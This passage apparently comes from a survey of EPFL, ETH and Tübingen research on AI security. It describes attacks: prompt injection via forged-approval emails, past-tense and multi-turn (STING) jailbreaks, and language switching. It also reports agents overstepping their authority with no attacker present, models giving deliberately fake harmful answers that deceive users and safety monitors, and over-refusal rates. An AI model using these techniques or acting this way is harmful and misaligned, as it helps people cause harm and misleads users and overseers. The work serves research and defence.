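In 2025, Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich took a different approach with CaMeL, a system that assumes hidden instructions will sometimes fool a language model and limits what can happen when they do. It extends software developer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to use one model that can act and another that reads untrusted text. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) wrote that he had seen alarmingly little progress against these attacks in the two and a half years before the CaMeL paper.

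Suppose Marta tells her assistant, "Send the March invoice to our new accountant. Her address is in Jonas's latest email." *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes the parts that would handle this request.

1. A planning model reads Marta's request, which the system trusts, and writes a short program. It never sees Jonas's email.

```
email   = get_latest_email(sender = "Jonas")
address = reader("Find the accountant's address", email)
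invoice = get_file("March invoice")
send_email(to = address, attachment = invoice)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and is the only part that can use the tools. It fetches the email and stores it.
3. A reading model gets the email and returns the address. It has no tools, so if the email tells it to forward Marta's inbox, it can't. At worst, it returns the wrong address.
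4. The interpreter attaches labels to every value. These record where the value came from and who may read it. It labels the address as coming from Jonas's email, and the invoice as a file that only Marta and her colleagues may read.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy, which is a small piece of code that looks at the action and the labels and returns "allow" or "deny".

Marta's company might allow files to be sent only to people who already have permission to read them. If an attacker has replaced the accountant's address with his own, sending the invoice would break this policy, and TechSpot reports that CaMeL can then block the action or ask the user to confirm it. With AgentDojo's simple defence, the agent would still have its tool for sending email, because Marta's task requires it, and the invoice would go to the attacker.

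In CaMeL, text that the reading model processes can't add a step to the program, whatever the policies are. It can change the values that the program uses, and protection against that depends on how good the policies are.

These restrictions make the agent less useful, but accounts differ on how much. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the AgentDojo results as showing that nearly all attacks were blocked and task performance was comparable to before. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that in the banking environment, CaMeL solved 37.5% of user tasks with its policies on. With them off, it solved about twice as many but let some attacks through. This test covers only 16 tasks, comes from the developers of a rival system, and compares CaMeL with a version of itself rather than with an ordinary agent. Banking may also be an unusually hard case, because the account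 number on a bill often comes from a file that the system can't trust.

Some attacks remain possible even with good policies. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers from ETH Zurich and EPFL, gives the example of a user who wants to email today's schedule to his boss. An instruction hidden in the calendar can change the email's contents but not its recipient. Similarly, a hotel's web page could cause the model that reads it to recommend that hotel. CaMeL also trusts whatever the user types, including text unwittingly copied from an attacker's website.

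*The LLMbda Calculus* points to a gap in CaMeL. If the program fails, CaMeL tries again, and the new attempt depends on error messages that untrusted data may have influenced. CaMeL censors these messages, but that gives no formal guarantee.

### The argument that agents may always remain vulnerable

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that separating instructions from data misses much of the problem. Abdelnabi works in Tübingen and Bagdasarian at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They imagine an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. Nothing in the email needs to look like a hidden command, so the agent has to know whether the approval is real.

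Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian borrow contextual integrity from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who holds that sharing information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the situation. A patient's diagnosis may go to her doctor but not to her employer. The norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared, such as consent. They apply the same five factors to an agent's actions. In their view, a prompt injection succeeds by misleading the agent about one of these factors, for example by claiming that the user has already consented.

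Their formal argument compares two situations that look the same to the agent. Suppose Jonas's email contains the accountant's real address. In another version of events, an attacker has taken over Jonas's account and written an identical email with an address of his own. Marta's assistant knows neither address and has no other way to check. Because it sees nothing that would distinguish the two cases, it must send the invoice with the same probability p in both:

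(chance of sending to the attacker) + (chance of refusing the real accountant) = p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of the two errors therefore has a probability of 50% or more. For example, an agent that always sends will always fall for the attack, while one that never sends will always refuse the real accountant.

The proof is short because it assumes the hard part, that the agent can't tell the two cases apart. This assumption fails if Marta confirms the address or the company keeps a list of verified contacts. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they have not proved that such pairs exist in every real system, but they argue that the ambiguity will become more common as agents do longer tasks with less supervision.

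Their experiments show that current defences handle false claims of permission badly. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply, and the other said only that a reply would be fine. Two programs that detect prompt injections scored between 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the user had asked only for a task such as a summary, Meta SecAlign replied to 88.2% of the emails that claimed authority, compared with 54.0% for the ordinary Llama model from which Meta built it.

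The researchers then had a language model rewrite the emails repeatedly, using feedback on each attempt. In 96.7% of 150 scenarios, at least one of three parallel runs got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised email within 15 attempts. The original emails had succeeded in 0.67%. The best emails also worked on other companies' models without further changes, succeeding 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. In other tests, the agents sometimes overstepped their authority with no attacker present.

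The test agent had instructions to act directly and not to ask the user whether to send. This removed the simplest way of checking a claim, so the rates may be lower for assistants that ask. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that people who approve many requests get tired and start to approve bad ones.

### Does the argument defeat CaMeL?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian did not test CaMeL, and the attack behind their 96.7% figure would probably fail against it. The user in those scenarios had not authorised sending any email. CaMeL's planning model would receive only a request to summarise the inbox, so it would write a program with no step that sends email, and no claim in an email, however convincing, could add one.

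They do criticise defences like CaMeL for cutting the agent off from outside content, so that it ignores genuine approvals as well as forged ones. This overstates what CaMeL does, because it lets the accountant's address pass from Jonas's email to the tool that sends the invoice if the policy allows it.

The real and forged addresses have identical labels, so the policy still has to treat them alike. A strict policy stops the attacker but also holds up the real accountant, while a lenient one lets both through. The theorem doesn't contradict CaMeL's guarantee, which is only that forbidden actions won't happen, not that every legitimate task will succeed. If the policy is to ask Marta, she may know which address is right, and the theorem then no longer applies.

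The refund is harder. A program could use the reading model to check whether the email mentions an approval, and issue the refund if it does. The interpreter would record that this answer came from an email but could not determine whether the email was true. A company that records approvals in its finance system could have the program look there instead. If managers approve refunds over the phone, the company would have to either pay on an unverified claim or have a person check each one.

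CaMeL is weakest when the user leaves the plan open. If Marta writes "deal with whatever Jonas needs", the planning model can't write a useful program without reading Jonas's email, which would expose it to any instructions hidden there. Many people want agents for this kind of work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and recommend building agents that can do fewer things.

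## EPFL: measuring jailbreaks and harmful use of agents

Researchers at EPFL in Lausanne have mostly studied cases where a user tries to get a model to help do harm, unlike prompt injection, where the user is the victim. Much of this work comes from Nicolas Flammarion's group, which began with the theory of how neural networks learn.

A network usually has many settings of its weights that fit the training data equally well but can perform very differently on new data. Andriushchenko, who did his doctorate in the group, lists papers from 2022 to 2024 on which settings work well on new data. He also helped build RobustBench before turning to the safety of language models.

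In safety training, developers show a model examples of harmful requests paired with refusals. They can't include every possible wording, so they rely on the model to generalise from a few examples of each kind of harm. Attackers look for wordings of harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse.

### Adapting the attack to the model

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, tested safety-trained models against attacks adapted to each one. They combined a handwritten prompt with an automated random search and reported a 100% success rate on models from several companies, including all three sizes of Meta's Llama-2 chat model. The rate is the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt worked, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmful.

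Llama-2 had seemed hard to jailbreak mainly because the attacks on it were weak. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) ran four known attacks on the smallest version. Three succeeded on at most 3% of requests, while the fourth, from the EPFL study, succeeded on 90%. Defences for image classifiers had looked robust for the same reason.

### Refusals that depended on the tense

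Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested a much simpler attack. They had a language model rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did these things in the past. They made 20 attempts per request and counted the attack as successful if any attempt worked. They used GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B as separate judges.

| Model | Direct request (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (Llama-3 judge) | Future tense (GPT-4 judge) |
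|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |

(Llama-3 had an extra instruction to refuse harmful requests, so its figures aren't directly comparable.)

The future tense worked less well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the safety training data may contain more harmful requests phrased as plans or hypothetical events, or that models may treat questions about history as more innocent. The attack also failed more often on subjects such as harassment and sexual content, where a few words are often enough to identify the topic. The models' refusals probably depended partly on such surface features.

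The researchers then tried to close the gap by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, mixed with ordinary conversations. They tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 5% of the mix, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to zero, so the model had learned to refuse past-tense requests that were not in the fine-tuning data. But it also refused 22% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, up from 3%. With refusals at 2% of the mix, the attack still worked on 24% of requests and the model refused 6% of the harmless ones.

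Refusals therefore seem to generalise to some changes in how a request is phrased but not to others. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that safety training tends to carry over to other languages, but it did not carry over to other tenses. A developer can fix such a gap once someone has found it, but fixing it doesn't help find the next one. For example, an older attack worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and only 1% of requests to GPT-4o, yet GPT-4o was more vulnerable to the past tense.

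The success rates in the table are for models that developers have since replaced. The rates may also have been too high at the time, because people have good reasons to ask how things were done in the past, and an answer can discuss a crime without helping anyone commit it. According to the GPT-4 judge, OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, failed on 84% and 78% of requests, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that many of the answers were too general to help an attacker much.

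### JailbreakBench

By 2024, researchers were publishing many jailbreaks with success rates that weren't comparable. They used different requests and judges, counted costs differently, and often kept their prompts secret. Chao and colleagues, from the University of Pennsylvania, ETH Zurich, EPFL and Sony AI, built JailbreakBench to fix as many of these problems as possible.

JailbreakBench has a fixed set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories taken from OpenAI's usage policies. More than half are new, and the rest come from earlier collections, many of which contained duplicates or requests that no model could fulfil. Each harmful request has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. One pair is a request to plan a fake charity and a request to describe businesses that have misused donations. The harmless requests test whether models refuse too much. Llama-2 refused more than 60% of them,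 while Vicuna, another open model, refused 9%.

JailbreakBench requires people who submit an attack to provide the prompts they used and state what the attacker could see of the model. Its website, which reuses RobustBench's code, also shows an attack's average number of queries when the organisers can count them. The organisers fixed the requests, the judge and the models' settings but left the attacks open, because an adaptive attack has to suit the defence. Their own first tests of defences instead reused prompts that had worked on the undefended models, and they say adaptive attacks might do better.

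Publishing working jailbreaks also helps people who want to misuse models. Chao and colleagues shared the prompts with leading AI companies before publication. They argue that the code for most attacks was already public, that search engines can find most of the requested information, and that developers can use the prompts to train safer models. This reasoning is weaker for agents, which can do things a search engine can't.

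### How the judge changes the result

Chao and colleagues also measured how often automated judges are wrong. They collected 200 jailbreak prompts with the models' answers and had three experts label them. The experts agreed about 95% of the time, and the majority vote determined each label. The researchers then added 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones and ran six judges on all 300.

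A judge can call a harmless answer harmful (a false positive) or miss a harmful one (a false negative). If t is an attack's true success rate, the rate that researchers will measure is:

measured rate = t × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − t) × false-positive rate

The last two columns show the results of this formula for attacks with true success rates of 10% and 50%.

| Judge | False positives | False negatives | Measured if truth is 10% | Measured if truth is 50% |
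|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for set phrases | 64.2% | 9.1% | 67% | 78% |
| HarmBench's judge | 26.8% | 12.7% | 33% | 57% |
| Llama Guard | 9.0% | 60.9% | 12% | 24% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 13.2% | 10.9% | 21% | 51% |
| GPT-4 | 10.0% | 9.1% | 18% | 50% |
| Llama-3 70B | 11.6% | 5.5% | 20% | 53% |

False positives matter most for weak attacks, because most of the answers are harmless and the judge can mistake any of them for harmful. Even the two best judges make an attack that succeeds 10% of the time look about twice as effective as it is. Searching for set phrases makes that attack look more effective than a 50% attack looks with GPT-4 as the judge. But the real distortion depends on the answers. Chao and colleagues deliberately included difficult examples, while a plain refusal rarely misleads a good judge.

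Repeated attempts increase the chance that a judge's mistake counts as a successful jailbreak. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of harmless answers and its mistakes are independent. After 20 harmless answers, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Mistakes on similar answers aren't independent, but an attack that stops at the first apparent success will still tend to record false ones. This may partly explain why the past-tense attack on GPT-4o had a success rate of 88% according to the GPT-4 judge and 65% according to the Llama-3 judge.

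Chao and colleagues chose Llama-3 70B as the official judge. It was about as accurate as GPT-4, and because its weights are public, anyone can rerun the test on the same model without a company changing it. Attackers are not allowed to use it while they search for jailbreaks, since they could end up with prompts that the judge wrongly counts as successful instead of prompts that jailbreak the target.

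### AgentHarm and OS-Harm

Researchers can check what an agent did as well as what it wrote. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) does this, so it relies much less on the judge. Andriushchenko, then at EPFL and Gray Swan AI, built the test with colleagues at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute.

AgentHarm has 110 harmful tasks, ten in each of 11 categories such as fraud, harassment and cybercrime. Each task comes in four versions, with more or less detail and with or without a hint about the tools, for a total of 440. Each task requires two to eight tools, usually in a particular order. The tools are simulated, so the search tool returns invented results and the email tool sends nothing.

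In one task, the agent has to find a forger and order a fake passport. A short program checks whether it used the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. A language model checks only whether the message asks for a passport with the details the user gave. The agent gets partial credit for passing some of the checks. Each task also has a harmless version, in this case reporting a lost passport to a consulate, which shows how well the agent performs when it has no reason to refuse.

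The researchers tested 15 models with direct requests and with a jailbreak that they had adapted slightly from one for chatbots.

| Model (2024) | Harm score, direct request | Refused | Harm score, jailbreak | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 1.1% | 80.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 48.9% | 72.7% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 78.5% | 56.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 68.7% | 16.7% |

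Some models carried out harmful tasks without a jailbreak. The jailbreak also didn't make the agents less capable, as jailbreaks sometimes do with chatbots. On the tasks it did not refuse, the jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9%, compared with 82% on the harmless versions. Andriushchenko and colleagues deliberately kept the tasks fairly easy, so a high score shows that an agent is willing to help and can follow several steps, but not that it could commit a real fraud.

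OS-Harm (Kuntz and colleagues, 2025), which Flammarion and Andriushchenko co-wrote, extends the approach to agents that operate a computer. Its tasks cover deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection, and cases where the agent misbehaves without an attacker. An automated judge scores the runs. OSGuard (2026) criticises such benchmarks for making the harmful goal or the attack obvious in many tasks. Its own tasks are ordinary, and the danger comes from how the agent carries them out.

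### STING: spreading a harmful goal over several turns

AgentHarm and OS-Harm mostly give the agent a single instruction, but a real user can keep talking. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) automates a persistent user with a system called STING. The team included Antoine Bosselut, who heads EPFL's NLP lab, and Andriushchenko, by then in Tübingen.

STING uses language models in four roles. A planner invents an innocent-looking identity for the user and divides the harmful goal into steps. An attacker talks to the target agent and tries to get it to carry out the steps in order. After each reply, one checker looks for a refusal and another decides whether the agent has completed the step. The attacker uses their feedback to retry the step or move to the next one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes every step. If a plan fails, STING tries another, with up to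 ten plans of ten turns each.

The researchers ran it on four versions of each of 44 AgentHarm tasks, for a total of 176 prompts. They scored the target's actions with AgentHarm's checks and compared the results with those for the original single requests.

| Target model | Score, single request | Score, STING with up to ten plans |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2% | 61.8% |
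| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0% | 32.3% |

The score roughly doubled for three of the five models. The increase for Gemini 3 Flash is within the margin of error, which is around five or six points for most of these figures.

Some of the increase probably comes from more attempts. STING's score is the best result from up to ten plans, while the single request was sent only once. In AgentHarm, five attempts instead of one raised the jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from about 65% to 80%. But retries alone don't explain the result. X-Teaming, an earlier multi-turn attack designed for chatbots, did worse than a single request on all five models even with five plans, while STING with five plans still did better.

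These five models all date from late 2025, and newer ones have since come out. GPT-5.1 scored about half as high on single requests as GPT-4o had in 2024, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored no lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different settings. In an article for EPFL, Petersen quotes Bosselut as saying that today's models are "generally smart enough to refuse" a plain request to hack someone's account, but that smaller, adapted requests are much more likely to work.

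### Measuring how soon an attack succeeds

A success rate doesn't show how much work an attack took. Talokar and colleagues borrowed a method from medical statistics, where researchers record how long patients survive as well as how many do. Let S be the number of the first plan that succeeds against a given goal. The discovery curve gives the share of goals for which an attack has succeeded by plan s, and adding up its values gives a single figure, the restricted mean jailbreak discovery (RMJD):

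Dis(s) = Pr(S ≤ s)

RMJD = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(s_max)

Suppose an attacker has five plans for each of ten goals. Against one agent, six goals succeed with the first plan and the other four never do. Against another agent, six goals also succeed, but only with the fifth plan. Both agents have a success rate of 60%, but the first has an RMJD of 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 and the second has 0.6, because the second takes an attacker much more effort to jailbreak.

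This measure depends on the attacking system as much as on the target. When the researchers replaced their planner with a weaker model, STING's average score against Qwen3-Next fell from 69.7% to 58.8%. Replacing only the attacker and the checkers made little difference. An agent that looks hard to break with one planner may therefore be easy to break with a better one.

Human reviewers mostly agreed with the automated checkers on a sample of the conversations. When the completion checker marked a step as done, it was right 99% of the time, and it identified 94% of completed steps. Checker errors are therefore a smaller problem here than in many chatbot studies.

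### Seven languages and a simple defence

Earlier studies had found that chatbots were easier to jailbreak in languages with little training data. Talokar and colleagues tested three of the agents in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu, and found no consistent pattern of this kind. GPT-5.1's score ranged from 31.8% in Chinese to 40.5% in Telugu, and the other two models' scores varied less.

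Attacks succeeded faster in some languages than in others. With Gemini 3 Flash, each new plan was more likely to work in French, Ukrainian or Urdu than in English. With Qwen3-Next, each new plan was less likely to work in Hindi or Telugu, mainly because the agent used its tools imperfectly in these languages and didn't complete the task.

An attacker who can choose among languages succeeds more often. STING succeeded against GPT-5.1 on 44.3% of the prompts in English, and on 77.3% in at least one of the seven languages. The 77.3% figure combines separate runs in each language, although Petersen describes it as attackers switching languages during an attack. It therefore also reflects about seven times as many attempts as the English figure.

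The most effective defence the researchers tried was an instruction telling the agent to refuse if the conversation as a whole revealed a harmful plan. With up to five plans in English, it cut Qwen3-Next's score from about 68% to 41% and lowered the score on harmless tasks by about 6%. For GPT-5.1, it reduced the harmful score by only 14%. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which screens individual messages, had almost no effect, probably because each message looks harmless by itself. The researchers did not design STING around any of these defences, so an adaptive attack might get past the instruction more often. Ayush Tarun told Petersen that far more research exposes weaknesses than offers practical defences.

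### Other work at EPFL

Rachid Guerraoui's group studies Byzantine-robust learning, in which many computers train a model together and some of them may send false updates. If the system averages the updates, a single false update can move the result by any amount. For example, the average of 1, 1, 2 and 1,000 is 251, while the median is 1.5. Robust methods use rules more like the median, although these can also ignore accurate updates from a computer whose data is unusual. Volkan Cevher's group works on the mathematics of optimisation, including adversarial training.

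EPFL's Machine Learning and Optimization Laboratory and the United Nations International Computing Centre produced a white paper that proposes a framework organisations can adapt to test whether a language model is safe and reliable enough for their purposes (EPFL, 2026). Martin Jaggi, who heads the laboratory, also leads the open Swiss model Apertus with Bosselut and Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*.

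## Tübingen: from robust vision to the alignment of language models

Machine learning researchers in Tübingen first became known for work on image classifiers, including Matthias Hein's AutoAttack and studies of shortcut learning from Matthias Bethge's lab. Several of them now study language models, and since 2025 they have been joined by researchers who describe their work as alignment. Much of the recent work in Tübingen concerns whether people can rely on AI systems to check, test or build other AI systems.

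### The institutions and their groups

The University of Tübingen does the teaching and employs professors such as Hein, Bethge and Ulrike von Luxburg, who works on the theory of machine learning. The Tübingen AI Center, its joint venture with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has 25 research groups and more than 300 scientists.

Most people working on language model safety in Tübingen have posts at the ELLIS Institute, and doctoral students connect them with the university. Andriushchenko co-supervises Alexander Panfilov with Jonas Geiping, Hardik Bhatnagar with Bethge, and Jeanne Salle with Sahar Abdelnabi. Andriushchenko, Abdelnabi and Geiping taught a new AI safety course at the university in the summer of 2026.

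Andriushchenko named his group AI Safety and Alignment, and the name of Abdelnabi's group, COMPASS, contains the phrase "People-Aligned Safe Systems". Geiping, who was in Tübingen before them, leads a group for "safety & efficiency-aligned learning", which uses "aligned" in a looser sense. According to TWIML AI's *Jonas Geiping*, he studies data poisoning, jailbreaks, watermarks and privacy, and how to define safety in a technically meaningful way.

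The new groups also brought different research questions. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Cooperative Machine Intelligence for People-Aligned Safe Systems* lists deceptive alignment among COMPASS's topics. Here the threat would be the model itself rather than an outside attacker. The model would behave as intended during training and testing because doing so helps it pursue other goals later.

Andriushchenko's interests changed more gradually. In his 2025 slides, he describes a doctorate on robustness and generalisation, two years on the safety of language models, and now a "science of AI safety". One of his open questions is whether safety follows empirical laws as models grow, get more time to reason or train on different data. The American funder Coefficient Giving supports his group with a $1 million grant, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding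 from Coefficient Giving* (2026).

### A limit on how strange a jailbreak may look

Hein's and Geiping's groups tried to define a limit for jailbreak attacks similar to the norm ball, which limits how far an attacker may change an image. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) counted how often short sequences of tokens occur in a trillion tokens of text. A prompt full of rare sequences gets a high perplexity, and the attacker may only use prompts whose perplexity is below a set limit.

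The researchers adapted well-known attacks to this limit and compared them. The attacks succeeded less often against modern safety-trained models than earlier papers had reported. Attacks that search for a prompt token by token did much better than recent ones in which a language model writes the prompt.

The limit covers only how a prompt looks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense questions read like ordinary English, so they would presumably pass.

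### Models that make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly have language models grade other models' answers and label their training data, because people are slow and expensive. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues, including Bethge and Geiping, call both uses AI oversight and ask what happens when the overseer resembles the model it oversees.

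They measured resemblance by comparing mistakes. Robert Geirhos, who had led the Tübingen study of shape and texture, and two colleagues introduced a measure called error consistency in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people. It corrects for the fact that two accurate models will often both be right by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

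Suppose two models take a test of ten questions with four options each. Both get the same five questions right and the same three wrong, and each gets a different one of the remaining two right. Each therefore scores 60%. Independent models with that accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 52% of questions (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). These two models do so on 80%, which gives an error consistency of 0.58.

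That figure is the same whether the models chose identical wrong answers or different ones. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, counts agreement only when the models choose the same option. Independent models would choose the same option on about 41% of these questions. If our two models chose the same wrong option on two of the three questions they both missed, they agree on seven questions and CAPA is 0.49. If they chose different wrong options on all three, CAPA is 0.15. CAPA can also use the probabilities that models give to each option, so that a 51–49 preference and a 49–51 preference count as nearly identical.

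The researchers then tested whether judges favour models like themselves. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam that covers 14 subjects, once with answer options and once without. They used the version with options to measure how accurate and how similar the models were. Nine language models, some of them among the 39, judged the free-form answers without an answer key.

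All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%. The correlation between similarity and the judge's score averaged 0.84. It was between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy, so accuracy alone did not explain the higher scores.

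Differences between models also affected training. Researchers at OpenAI had found that a large model can learn from a smaller model's labels and outperform it. Goel and colleagues repeated this with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The large models began at 75.1% accuracy and reached 82.5% after training on labels from the smaller models, which scored 79.2% themselves. The large models gained more when the two models in a pair made different mistakes, presumably because the smaller model then had knowledge that the larger one lacked.

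However, better models seem to differ less. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

The overlap limits how much a second AI judge can help. If the first judge misses 10% of harmful answers, a second that also misses 10%, but independently of the first, would leave only 1% undetected, while one that misses the same answers would leave the full 10%.

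These findings all come from questions with known answers, and the link between similarity and biased judging is a correlation. To show causation, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it worse, and nobody has a good way to do that. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so the results may not apply to current commercial ones.

### When the target is more capable than the attacker

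In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, including Geiping and Andriushchenko, looked for the kind of empirical law that Andriushchenko had asked about. Companies often hire people to red-team a model, or attack it to find its weaknesses, before releasing it. The team wanted to know whether people can still do this once models are more capable than they are.

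They used language models as attackers so that they could vary the attacker's ability. They removed the refusals of 22 open models and ran them against 29 target models, which gave more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They used four existing attacks in which the attacker writes persuasive prompts and learns from the replies. Their success rate is the share of 50 harmful requests for which at least one of up to 25 attempts worked, using the best of the four attacks.

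An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. Targets with higher scores were harder to break, and their vulnerability dropped quickly once they outscored the strongest attacker.

For an individual target, the researchers could predict success from the capability gap. They put both scores through the same log-odds formula that LiRA uses, so that going from 90% to 95% counts as a bigger step than going from 50% to 55%:

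gap = log(a / (1 − a)) − log(t / (1 − t))

Here a is the attacker's score and t the target's. If s is the success rate, the median line across the targets is:

log(s / (1 − s)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

Panfilov and colleagues then assumed that a human red-teamer would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro and asked how such a person would do against better and better models. Putting four target scores into the formula gives:

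| Target's score | Gap | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 1.69 | 89% |
| 85% | 0.44 | 49% |
| 89.8% | 0 | 31% |
| 95% | −0.77 | 11% |

The same formula gives developers a reason to retest models they have already released. Against a target that scores 85%, an attacker that scores 62% would succeed on 5% of requests, and one that scores 80% would succeed on about 20%. An unchanged model can therefore become easier to break when someone publishes a better open model.

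A curve fitted only to results for Qwen target models closely matched the results for Google's and OpenAI's reasoning models. But four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training. Three of the four are Llama 2 models, which are known for refusing harmless requests too.

The forecast for human red-teamers is the weakest part. It treats a person as a language model with a fixed exam score, while real red-teamers reuse a trick that worked on one request when they try the next. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, models' capability was only weakly related to their robustness against human attackers. The contest tested prompt injections, not jailbreaks, so both findings could hold.

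The study also covers only attacks that resemble human persuasion. It leaves out token-by-token searches, which Boreiko and colleagues had found more effective. An attacker's success correlated more strongly with its scores in subjects like psychology than with its scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that persuasive skill explains this, but the scores come from multiple-choice exams, which don't measure persuasion directly.

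### Fake harmful answers

A judge that counts successful jailbreaks can also misclassify responses. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2025) reports that some leading models answer harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but is subtly wrong or harmless in practice. For example, a model might give a forger confident instructions that could not produce a usable passport.

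Every monitor they tested that reads only the model's output misclassified these answers as real jailbreaks. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, detected them reliably. The researchers could not find out why some models give such answers and others, even in the same family, don't. More capable models were better at producing them.

If so, automated judges overstate jailbreak success most for the most capable targets. Panfilov and colleagues also counted successes with a judge that reads outputs, so the true decline could be steeper than their curves show.

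The behaviour protects the public from a forger, but it is a problem for alignment. Developers train models to be honest, helpful and harmless, and here a model resolved a conflict between these aims by misleading its user. Nobody had asked it to, and an ordinary safety test would not have detected the deception.

### PostTrainBench

Many AI researchers expect agents to take over parts of AI research. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents can already do such work without help. Rank is one of Andriushchenko's doctoral students, and Bethge is a co-author. The Bethge Lab now describes its subject as "continual self-improvement", meaning agents that get better with use.

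Post-training turns a base model, which only predicts the next word, into a useful assistant, and it includes safety training. In PostTrainBench, an agent gets a small base model, a test on which to improve the model's score, internet access, one graphics processor and ten hours. It has to find data, write the training code and hand in a trained model. Rank and colleagues used four base models and seven tests, so each agent faced 28 combinations.

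They weighted each test in inverse proportion to the gap in scores between the base models and the official versions, which companies had post-trained. A point on AIME, a mathematics competition, is worth about three times as much as a point on function calling, where a model has to write a correct command for a tool. The best agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software.

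| Test | Base model | Base model shown examples | Best agent | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| School mathematics | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Programming | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| Health advice | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
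| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

The agent tripled the base models' average, but much of the gain came from teaching them to answer in the right format. The second column shows how the base models did with a few worked examples in the prompt and no training. Outside function calling, the agent's models did about as well as these or worse. Function calling accounts for roughly a third of the agent's gain.

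Agents sometimes beat the companies on a single test. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Google had trained its model for many purposes, so this doesn't mean the agent could have replaced Google's engineers.

Newer agents do better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averages 36.5% on Qwen3-4B, one of the four base models, where the official version gets 44.8%. Those figures are not comparable with the 23.2%, which covers all four models.

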